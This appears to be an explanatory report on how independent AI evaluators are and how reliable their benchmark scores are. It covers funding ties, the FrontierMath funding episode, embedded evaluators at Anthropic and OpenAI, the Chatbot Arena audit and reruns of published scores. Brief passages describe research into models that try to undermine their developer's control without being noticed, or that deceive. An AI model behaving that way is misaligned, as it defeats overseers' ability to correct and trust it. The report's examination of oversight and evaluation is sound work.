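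George Cameron and Micah Hill-Smith, the founders of Artificial Analysis, said in a Latent Space podcast interview (*Artificial Analysis*, 2026) that they repeat each test often enough to know the company's index to within about one point, with 95% confidence. This is more than most of the benchmark papers in Bean and colleagues' survey did. But repeating a test can't correct a wrong answer in its answer key or a badly chosen weight in the index.

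### Testing through anonymous accounts

Artificial Analysis has its own check that peer review could not provide. AI companies sometimes give an evaluator private access to a model, which might be better or faster than the one paying customers get, and the evaluator could not tell from the answers alone.

Artificial Analysis tests the ability and speed of AI models through accounts it opens without using its own internet domain, so that the AI companies can't tell who is running the tests. Its founders call this a "mystery shopper" policy. According to Latent Space, Artificial Analysis tells the companies about the policy in advance. None has objected, apparently because each wants to be sure that its competitors can't cheat either.

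The policy probably deters cheating even if Artificial Analysis uses it only occasionally, since a company caught serving a special model would lose a lot of credibility. But the evaluator can't compare the private model with the public one until the public one is available, so a score published on launch day may depend on the private connection alone. Anonymous accounts also can't reveal contamination, and neither can a reproduction. And since Artificial Analysis does the checking itself, outsiders have to trust its account of the results. It would help if Artificial Analysis published the number of anonymous runs and the largest difference they found.

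### Who pays the evaluators

Peer reviewers can approve an evaluator's method even if the evaluator has strong reasons to favour one company, and independence does not guarantee a good test.

Artificial Analysis does not charge for a place on its website. It earns money from businesses that subscribe to its reports and from private tests, some of which it runs for the AI companies it ranks. When asked whether it pays full price to use those companies' models, Hill-Smith and Cameron said there was a mix of arrangements. Artificial Analysis lists among its backers Adam D'Angelo, who has been a director of OpenAI, and Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who both went to work for Meta in 2025. The company's word "independent" therefore refers to how it runs its public tests, not to whether it does business with the companies it tests. None of this is evidence that the scores are biased.

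Arena depends on AI companies more directly. Zhang names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta among its main customers. They use it to test unreleased models on the public under anonymous labels, and can then launch the version people like best. Arena raised $100 million from investors in May 2025, soon after becoming a company. Researchers who audited it that year argued that private testing favoured large companies, which Arena disputed.

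METR has the strictest funding rules of the six. It relies on donations, apart from a small contract with the European AI Office, and refuses gifts that employees of leading AI companies make or direct. It has taken no funding from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models, which it describes as significant. METR's founder, posting on a forum as elizabethbarnes, wrote that METR had accepted no payment from the leading companies for running evaluations and had to compete with them for staff.

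Evaluators can have social as well as financial ties to AI companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties that close to a client would have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and points out that Anthropic can withdraw any powers it has granted METR.

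METR's record provides some evidence on the other side. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) examined the argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research, and did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". Evaluators with social ties to the company were evidently able to publish criticism of it. One critical review can't show that such ties never soften a judgement, however, and Gyges's point about authority doesn't depend on whether METR is biased, because even an impartial evaluator could lose its access after an unfavourable report.

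### Firms that sell training data and rank models

Scale AI has a conflict of interest that the other evaluators mostly avoid, because it sells training data to AI companies and also publishes rankings of their models. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) examines what could go wrong and notes that Scale AI listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while it was ranking their models.

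Such a firm might deliberately choose test questions that suit its clients, but Bansal and Maini focus more on how bias could arise when everyone acts in good faith. The firm might use similar questions in its training data and its tests, or employ the same experts to write example answers for training and to judge test answers. A model trained on those experts' writing would learn to answer the way they like, and they would then give it good marks.

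To estimate the size of this second effect, Bansal and Maini simulated two data firms, with an AI model standing in for the staff of each. GPT-4o played the experts at company Alpha, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played those at company Beta. The two had almost the same rating on Chatbot Arena, so neither firm had clearly better experts. The experiment had three steps:

1. Both "firms" answered the same 10,000 instructions.
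2. Bansal and Maini trained one copy of a small open model, from the French company Mistral, on Alpha's answers and another copy on Beta's.
3. The two trained models answered 805 new questions, and each firm judged which answers were better.

| Judge | Preferred the model trained by Alpha | Preferred the model trained by Beta |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha (GPT-4o) | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Beta (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

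Each judge voted for its own student model more often than the other judge did. Bansal and Maini measure this self-preference by dividing the difference between the two judges' votes for a student model by the sum of those votes. It is (407 − 314) / (407 + 314), or 12.9%, for GPT-4o and (489 − 396) / (489 + 396), or 10.5%, for Claude.

The gap between 12.9% and 10.5% comes from dividing the same 93-vote difference by two different numbers. Both judges cast 803 votes, so every vote that Alpha's model loses when the judge changes goes to Beta's model. They suggest that the gap may reflect different ways of judging, but this is incorrect. Changing the judge moved about 11.6% of the votes. The experiment can't show which judge was more biased, because there was no neutral judge for comparison. The two models may have been equally good and Claude favoured its own, or Beta's model may have been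 better and GPT-4o underrated it.

Bansal and Maini converted the votes into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Alpha's model led by 7 points when Alpha was the judge and trailed by 81 when Beta was. A shift of this size would matter on a leaderboard, since companies have boasted about leads of 5 to 20 points.

The main limit of the simulation is that it used AI models in place of human annotators. Language models tend to favour text like their own, and in this experiment a single model wrote all of a firm's training answers and then judged all of the results. A real firm employs many people with different tastes, who may never have seen the training data for the model they are judging, so the effect with human annotators could well be smaller. Bansal and Maini also write that they did not see this bias in Scale AI's rankings at the time. Maini had an interest of his own, since he was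 working for DatologyAI, another training-data company.

They recommend that evaluators publicly disclose their financial ties to the companies they rank, and that data firms separate their training and testing staff, as banks must do with some of their departments. Since then, Scale AI has acquired a further conflict of interest. In June 2025, according to Zhang, Meta paid $14.8 billion for 49% of the company, so Scale AI now ranks its largest shareholder's models against those of that shareholder's competitors. Separating training and testing staff would not remove this conflict, because it affects the whole company.

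### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A non-profit can also have a client that creates a conflict of interest. In November 2024, Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25%.

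The same day, Epoch AI added an acknowledgement to its preprint that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. Earlier versions had not mentioned this. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's support, according to a complaint posted on the forum LessWrong in January 2025.

Besides providing money, OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and had access to most of them with their solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's leaders, explained on LessWrong that the contract had barred Epoch AI from disclosing the funding or the access until around o3's launch. He said it had been a mistake not to bargain harder to be open with the contributors. OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train its models on the problems.

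Access to the problems could have inflated OpenAI's score even if the company kept that promise. Suppose a company tests ten versions of a model on the same 300 problems and announces the best result. Even without training on the problems, the winning score will tend to be too high, because the company has partly selected for luck on those problems. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but outsiders could not rule it out. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said that he believed the score but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it before running its own test.

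Epoch AI then published an account of who owned the problems and who could see them. It also withheld the solutions to about 50 problems from OpenAI, because a model that did much better on the other problems than on these would arouse suspicion. For the same reason, it withheld some of the solutions to a later, harder set of problems, which OpenAI also funded.

When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got a score of about 10%, compared with OpenAI's score of about 25%. OpenAI had used 180 problems, which gives its score a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 31%. Epoch AI used 290, which gives an interval of about 6.5% to 13.5%. The two intervals don't overlap, so chance can't explain the difference.

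The gap has several more ordinary explanations. The two sets of problems differed. OpenAI may also have used a more powerful harness and let the model work for longer, and its December chart included a lower score, close to Epoch AI's, for o3 run with less computing. The model had also changed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 on a different benchmark in December, confirmed that the version on sale was not the one it had tested. Memorised answers are a less likely explanation, since OpenAI could read most of the problems in Epoch AI's test too, and a model that had memorised them should have done well there. This reasoning applies only to the public version of o3, because nobody outside OpenAI has run FrontierMath on the December version.

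Peer review might have revealed the funding slightly sooner. NeurIPS requires authors to declare who paid for their work, and Epoch AI's contract would have prevented an honest declaration. However, authors add the declaration after acceptance because review is double-blind, so the reviewers would have judged the problems without knowing that OpenAI had the solutions.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

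By late 2026 the largest AI companies were letting some evaluators work inside their offices. These evaluators examine the companies' own tests and safety claims, which reverses the usual direction of outside review. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited use of a model, little information and little time, which makes their results less reliable. Working inside the companies could solve this problem. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it.

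In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to its own employees'. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. METR publishes its own findings. Anthropic can't block a report but can require METR to remove certain sensitive information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists the company's expectations of evaluators, including that they own no shares in the company they assess. It also names the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture has had a commercial partnership with Anthropic since December 2025, which makes its independence harder to defend than METR's.

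OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements with four organisations, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls pilots. Their tasks and terms differ:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, and whether anyone would notice, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
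- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far.
- Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, has six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers and will publish some of what it learns.

Transluce's task comes closest to outside review as defined here, because it examines a company's tests and not just the model. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses the terms with unusual openness. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI provides the computing and had to approve the staff. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request the removal of non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. It can disclose which access requests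 OpenAI refused, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete report.

Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. But OpenAI may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how any cuts affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and welcomes the choice of evaluators, though Goodfire's role looks to him like contract work. OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication.

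NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports critics' view that the pilots fall well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that evaluators could not read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to its employees. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Transluce, like the critics, says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

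METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR saw confidential data and was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. More access would not have solved this problem. METR had the right to disclose the removal, and it listed the kinds of evidence that were missing.

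After the chair of the House of Commons business committee asked about the redactions in METR's report, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied on December 4 that the company could not give the committee the complete version. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". White also wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, so it was not hiding a hostile report. METR had concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

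As METR acknowledges, much of the missing evidence was open to several interpretations. This makes its absence more serious, because an outsider who sees only METR's interpretation can't judge how much the conclusion depends on it. Relying on a competent person who has seen the evidence is more reasonable when a test has one right answer. Such redactions can be avoided. Earlier in 2026, METR assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, nothing the companies removed was important to its conclusions.

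Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) distinguishes access from evidence in its title and asks how to ensure that access produces useful results. In METR's work at Anthropic, for example, access lets six people form an opinion, but everyone else still has to decide whether to believe them. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports. Hugging Face was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

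All of these arrangements are voluntary, and the company chooses which evaluators get access. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims therefore rest entirely on tests by the companies or by evaluators they have chosen. It proposes a separate body to accredit evaluators and arrange their funding. An evaluator funded through this body would have less to lose by displeasing a particular company, although the company would still control access.

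*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes a state law of July 2026 that requires large developers of the most advanced AI to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. No other state had passed such a requirement. A developer can cancel a voluntary audit programme after a bad result, but it could not cancel these audits. However, an annual audit does not check every benchmark score a developer announces, and a company that releases a model each month will have published many scores before the auditors arrive.

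### Speed, secrecy and cost

Evaluators have plausible reasons for avoiding journals. Review takes too long, could expose secret benchmark questions, and requires money and staff time.

Delay matters less for a method, because an evaluator can submit it once and reuse it. METR kept publishing new measurements while NeurIPS was considering its paper. Delay is a bigger problem for Artificial Analysis, which replaces tests in its index as models master them, so a six-month review might approve a version no longer in use. Even then, Artificial Analysis would carry over much of its method to the next version, including how it asks questions, extracts answers and decides how often to repeat a test.

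Secrecy is a stronger reason to avoid outside review, but it applies to only some of an evaluator's methods. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, recognise that evaluators need to protect questions they have held back, just as AI companies need to protect their models. Secret questions are unsuitable for a conference that expects reviewers to open the data, but an evaluator could show them to two or three outside experts under a confidentiality agreement and publish a sample. The prompt, the scoring program, the number of attempts and the names of the evaluator's clients do not need the same protection. An evaluator that tests a model over the internet also has to send the questions to the company that runs it. That company could use them, so it makes little sense to trust it with the questions and refuse them to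 a reviewer who has no model to train.

Cost is the least convincing of the three for the larger organisations. Arena, with $100 million from its first investors, can afford to have someone write a paper. The concern is more serious for Artificial Analysis, which had just over 20 employees at the start of 2026, and for METR, where a researcher who spends a month answering referees is not assessing a model. Latent Space reports that Artificial Analysis spent only hundreds of dollars running models for its first tests and that its costs have since risen enormously. This burdens outsiders who want to repeat the work more than reviewers who only read about it. If an evaluator published the models' answers to its non-secret questions, anyone could check the scoring without paying to run the models again.

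## The outside audit of Chatbot Arena and the reply

Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its votes, so outsiders can check part of its work without permission. In April 2025, when the company was still called LMArena and its site Chatbot Arena, thirteen researchers released an audit titled *The Leaderboard Illusion*. The audit (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the site gave a few large AI companies an unfair advantage. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena welcomed some of the audit's recommendations but disputed many of its findings.

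Both sides had something at stake. Eight of the thirteen auditors worked for Cohere or its research laboratory, and Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing that visitors saw one of Cohere's models less often than proprietary ones. LMArena was becoming a business that sells services to the companies it ranks.

### From votes to scores

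Visitors to Arena vote for one of the two answers they compare or for a tie. Only votes cast while the models are anonymous count, according to Arena's *FAQ*. The share of votes a model wins is a poor measure of its quality, because some models face stronger opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for rating competitors from paired contests. It gives each AI model a score, R. Leaving ties aside, the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their scores:

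P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of beating the other. A model that leads by 100 points has a 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64%, chance of winning. Arena's software computes the scores that make the recorded votes most probable.

Suppose model A wins 64 of 100 votes against model B, B wins 64 of 100 against model C, and A and C have never been compared. The method rates A 100 points above B and B 100 points above C, so A leads C by 200 points and should win 76% of the votes between them. Arena can therefore rank hundreds of models even though many pairs are rarely compared. But the method assumes that a model's strength stays the same from one opponent to the next, which may not be true if A and B were compared mostly on coding prompts and B and C mostly on poems.

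Scores also depend partly on luck. Singh and colleagues give a standard error of about 347/√n points for a model with n votes against evenly matched opponents. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

### Models under code names

If a company tests several unreleased variants under code names and releases the one with the highest score, only that score appears on the leaderboard. This is selective reporting, even if every vote is honest.

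The audit covered 243 models from 42 providers, using about 2 million battles (comparisons of two models' answers) and old copies of the leaderboard. LMArena's published data left out the unreleased models, so Singh and colleagues wrote a program to find them. Between January and March 2025, it collected about 150 battles a day and prompted the models to identify themselves. The site discards votes from such conversations, so the program should not have affected the ranking.

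In 5,864 battles, the auditors found 64 private models whose makers they could identify, including 27 from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. On the leaderboard for models that interpret images, a smaller search found 16 more from Meta. These counts are estimates, because a model can misidentify its maker. Several systems that identified themselves as ChatGPT belonged to LMArena, as their code names showed, and two of Meta's 27 models identified themselves only once each.

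Meta released Llama 4 in early April 2025. One version, Llama 4 Maverick, reached second place on the leaderboard, but visitors had voted for an experimental variant that Meta had adapted to human preferences, which differed from the Maverick model people could download. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the variant was customised. LMArena released more than 2,000 battle results for public review and said it would add the downloadable version to the site.

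Singh and colleagues called private testing an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena replied that it had published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024 and that any provider could test as many variants as the site had capacity for. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

Each side was partly right, because the policy was public and open to everyone but still favoured the companies that knew about it. LMArena promised to "explicitly state" in a future version that everyone could test multiple variants, which suggests that the old version had not made this clear. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories, and wrote that Cohere had tested none before their own experiments.

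LMArena first responded that it published only the score of the model a company released. Willison, in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025), objected that this did not answer the main complaint, because a company could see the private scores before deciding which model to release.

### What the best of many tests is worth

The two sides gave very different estimates of how much a company could gain this way. Singh and colleagues simulated variants' scores by drawing them at random from a normal distribution with an average of 1,200, and the best of 10 scored about 100 points above the average. LMArena objected that the auditors had chosen the spread of the distribution arbitrarily and that the result had nothing to do with its site. It estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

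The best of 10 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50 is 2.25 above it. Dividing each estimated gain by the matching figure gives the implied standard deviation of the variants' scores.

| Estimate | Variants | Gain in points | Expected best, in standard deviations | Implied spread in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit, main simulation | 10 | 100 | 1.54 | 65 |
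| Audit, appendix | 20 | 50 | 1.87 | 27 |
| LMArena | 50 | 11 | 2.25 | 5 |

The audit's two figures are inconsistent, since testing more variants from the same distribution can't produce a smaller gain. A spread of 65 points also seems too large. With that spread, two variants picked at random would differ by 73 points on average, and the better one would win about 60% of the votes between them.

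LMArena's figure of 11 points seems too small for a different reason. If 50 variants were identical and each got 3,000 votes, luck alone would put the best one about 14 points above the average (2.25 × 6.3). Singh and colleagues get 17.7 for this case because they use an approximation that is about a quarter too high. LMArena's figure is lower than both, so it doesn't allow for any real differences between variants.

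Without telling LMArena, Cohere submitted two identical copies of its model Aya-Vision-8B to the live site. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error, roughly 20 to 27 points either way, overlapped. It was right that the gap was noise, but the auditors' point was that a company could publish the higher score.

Cohere also submitted two variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which did well on different benchmarks. They scored 1,097 and 1,059. If this 38-point gap is typical, the spread between variants is about 34 points, including luck. One pair is weak evidence, but this estimate is closer to the 27 points in the audit's appendix than to 65 or 5.

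New votes remove the part of a variant's lead that comes from luck, but not the part that reflects a real difference. Suppose a company tests 27 variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a value that Singh and colleagues use as an example. With 3,000 votes per variant, luck adds a standard error of 6.3 points, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(20² + 6.3²), or about 21. The best of the 27 would score about 2 standard deviations, or 42 points, above the average variant. About 38 of these points reflect a real difference and 4 are luck.

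After the release, new visitors vote on the chosen variant, and its earlier luck does not affect their votes. If Arena counts only the new votes, the expected 4 points of luck disappear. If it combines 3,000 old votes with 3,000 new ones, 2 of those points remain. More votes will not remove the other 38 points, because this variant really is better at winning votes than the other variants are on average.

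LMArena was therefore right that the effect of luck is small and fades, but the larger effect remains. LMArena regards that effect as a benefit, arguing that a good benchmark should help companies find their best models. This defence is reasonable if a buyer wants the exact variant that visitors voted on.

The defence is weaker when people use the leaderboard to compare companies. If two companies' models are equally good on average but only one company tests 27 variants, that company will probably rank higher. The chosen variant may also be better at pleasing voters without being more useful. Willison notes that bulleted lists and answers of a particular length tend to do well on the site, which is a problem of construct validity.

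### Who gets the data

Testing on Arena also gives companies data. A company that runs its own model for the site receives every prompt sent to that model, while a provider whose model runs on someone else's service may get only a 20% sample on request. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 downloadable models with restrictive licences had together received 29.7%, and the 41 with open-source licences 8.9%.

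LMArena objected that open models made up 40.9%, not the 8.8% reported in the version of the audit it was answering. The two sides were counting different things. The audit's two groups of downloadable models add up to 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

The auditors and LMArena also disagreed about how often visitors saw each model. On February 28, 2025, OpenAI's new GPT-4.5 appeared in 34 of the 100 battles the auditors' program collected, while no model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI appeared in more than 3.4% of battles on any day they counted. Comparing each provider's highest daily figure exaggerates the gap somewhat, because providers with many models have more chances of a high one. LMArena said it showed the best models more often to improve the site for visitors. Its scoring method can correct for uneven sampling, but the company behind a model that is shown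 more often still gets more data.

Singh and colleagues tested whether Arena data helps by training three copies of a small Cohere model with different shares of Arena conversations. GPT-4o then compared each copy's answers to the 500 prompts in the Arena-Hard test with those of a small Llama model. The auditors also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Arena conversations in the training data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
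|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The audit describes the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a gain of 112%. LMArena objected that Arena-Hard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the experiment did not show such a gain on Chatbot Arena. Arena-Hard takes its prompts from the site, and the two rank models similarly, but this might not hold for a model trained on Arena conversations. The experiment does suggest that training on Arena data helps a model answer this kind of prompt without improving its general knowledge. Repeated prompts may be one reason, since 7.3% of the prompts Cohere received from the site in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

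The audit's last criticism was that LMArena had stopped showing many models without announcing it. LMArena officially listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues counted 205 that had almost disappeared from battles. These included 80% of the proprietary models and 88% to 89% of the downloadable ones.

A retired model keeps a score based on old prompts while visitors' interests change. The share of prompts in Russian, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. In a simulation with four models, the auditors showed that retiring one could change the ranking of the others. They invented the win rates, so the simulation proves that the problem can occur but not that it distorted LMArena's ranking.

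### What changed afterwards

LMArena said it was working with the auditors to amend their claims. NeurIPS accepted the paper later in 2025, so a critique of an evaluator can pass review without the special track that Schaeffer and colleagues want. The preprint's abstract named Meta, Google and OpenAI, but the abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* on the conference's website refers instead to "one provider" with 27 variants and to the "top two providers" by share of data. The conference abstract keeps the data shares and the 112% gain, which it attributes to Arena-Hard, as the revised preprint did. Singh and colleagues' conference slides showed a simulation of two competing companies and left out the claim of 100 points.

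Arena has adopted one of the audit's five main recommendations in full. The table compares all five with the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 30, 2026) and a newer version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Arena's rules in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all variants | Companies get the scores of unreleased models privately |
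| Limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and downloadable models | No such rule |
| Choose pairs in the way that best reduces uncertainty | Usually equal chances, with adjustments such as for visitors' experience |
| List all retired models | Public list |

If Arena first tested a model anonymously, it now marks the model's score as preliminary until it has collected "enough fresh votes" after the release. LMArena had planned to do this only for companies that tested more than 10 models in parallel, and to require 2,000 new votes. The current rule covers more models but does not specify how many votes are needed. In July 2026, Arena also recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onwards, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

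Another rule could prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 episode. A company that wants a leaderboard score before officially releasing a model must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

In mid-2025, LMArena promised in its *Chatbot Arena Policy* to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 1, so that others could reproduce it. In its 2026 rules, Arena promises only "a fraction" of the site's data, but still says that "anyone can audit our leaderboard using publicly released data". With only some of the votes, outsiders can test the ranking code and roughly estimate scores, but they can't reproduce the published ranking exactly.

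### What only Arena's records could settle

| Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| How many battles did each listed model take part in? | Public copies of the leaderboard |
| Which models had almost stopped appearing? | Public copies of the leaderboard |
| How many private variants did each company test? | The auditors' program gave an estimate; Arena has the full count |
| What did each private variant score? | Arena's records |
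| Did Arena discard the right votes as suspicious? | Arena's unprocessed data |

Singh and colleagues could show from public data that battles were unevenly distributed and that many models had largely disappeared from the site. They needed their own program to discover the private variants, and they could run experiments with unreleased models only because Cohere was a competitor. They could not learn what Meta's 27 variants had scored, so they could not show how much Meta had gained by testing them.

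Some faults are also much easier to find from inside Arena. In May 2026, Arena reported that voters in a new type of battle favoured the answer on the left, and favoured models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the conversation. It corrected for both biases by adding terms to its Bradley-Terry calculation.

Willison asked for a note beside each top model giving the number of variants its maker tested and their scores. Arena could settle much of the argument by publishing only the typical spread among a company's variants, without naming the company. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, picking the top scorer of 27 variants after 3,000 votes each brings a lasting gain of about 6 points. If the standard deviation is 27 points, the gain is about 53 points, enough for the chosen variant to win 58% of votes against an average one.

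## Running published scores again

Nobody can repeat Arena's ranking exactly, because its visitors wrote their own prompts and won't all return to write the same ones. A benchmark with fixed questions is easier to repeat if the model is still available and someone pays for the run. Evaluators who reran one popular test mostly confirmed the companies' scores, but engineers who inspected the tasks in two other tests found many more problems.

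### Company scores on GPQA-Diamond

Epoch AI compared the GPQA-Diamond scores of eight leading models with the results of its own runs.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
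| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

No published score differs from Epoch AI's by more than one standard error. Epoch AI concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare. It also found no sign that companies had raised their scores by asking each question many times and submitting the most common answer.

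The standard errors are large because the test is short. For a model that answers 80% of 198 questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 198), or 2.8 percentage points. Epoch AI's method can therefore detect only large exaggerations. Google could have published any score from 79.7% to 89.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro without the difference counting as significant.

Google's and Epoch AI's scores can be compared more strictly because both used the same 198 questions. Most of the standard error comes from which questions are on the test, and that affects both scores equally. The rest comes from randomness in the model's answers. If both organizations averaged 16 runs at around 80%, this randomness would give the difference between their scores a standard error of at most 1 point. A gap of 2.8 points, as for Llama 4 Maverick, would then probably come from different settings.

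Of the seven scores that companies reported themselves, six were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference was 1.1 points. (Mistral had published no score, so Epoch AI used one from another evaluator that Mistral endorsed.) Seven coin tosses give six or more heads about 6% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that companies' scores tend to be slightly high. Companies also know best how to run their own models, which could raise their scores without any exaggeration.

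Epoch AI tested only one model per company, on a multiple-choice test that is easy to run. The gap between published and rerun scores is sometimes larger on other tests, as with o3 on FrontierMath.

### Why honest runs differ

Some score differences come from the service that hosts the model. When Epoch AI ran open-weight models through different hosts, one host never received the setting for how long OpenAI's model should reason, so the model scored the same at all three levels. Hosts also had more trouble with a newly released model than with an established one, and evaluators are usually in a hurry to test new models. Evaluators could use the developer's own service as a reference, but it often gives weaker guarantees about data security, which matters if the questions are secret.

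Companies also change their own test settings between releases. Anthropic did so with nearly every release from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.7. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and gave it a command line, a file editor and a planning tool. For Claude 4 it ran all 500 tasks, removed the planning tool and turned reasoning off. It averaged the results of 5 attempts for Opus 4.5, 25 attempts with reasoning on for Opus 4.6, and 5 attempts at maximum reasoning effort for Opus 4.7.

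OpenAI was more consistent. From o3-mini onwards it used the same 477 tasks, and where it described its method, it averaged four attempts. Google gave few details for Gemini 2.5, but for Gemini 3 it averaged ten attempts and apparently used all 500 tasks. These companies' scores come from different tests, so a chart that puts them side by side is not a like-for-like comparison.

If a model solves 400 of OpenAI's 477 tasks, its score is 83.9%. On all 500 tasks, it would score 80.0% if it failed the 23 missing ones and 84.6% if it solved them. That 4.6-point range is large compared with the progress companies were reporting. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best published score had risen 6 points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

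Averaging several attempts makes a score steadier but doesn't raise it on average, while a majority vote can. Suppose a model gets a problem right 60% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. The most common of nine independent answers will be right about 73% of the time. On the AIME mathematics problems, OpenAI took a vote of 64 answers for o1 and 8 for o3. For GPT-5, it seems to have dropped the vote and let the model use tools. OpenAI warned readers against directly comparing scores with and without tools.

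Some of these changes have ordinary explanations. For example, a company rushing to prepare for a launch may plan ten runs, lose several to technical faults and report the average of the rest.

### Outside testers before a launch

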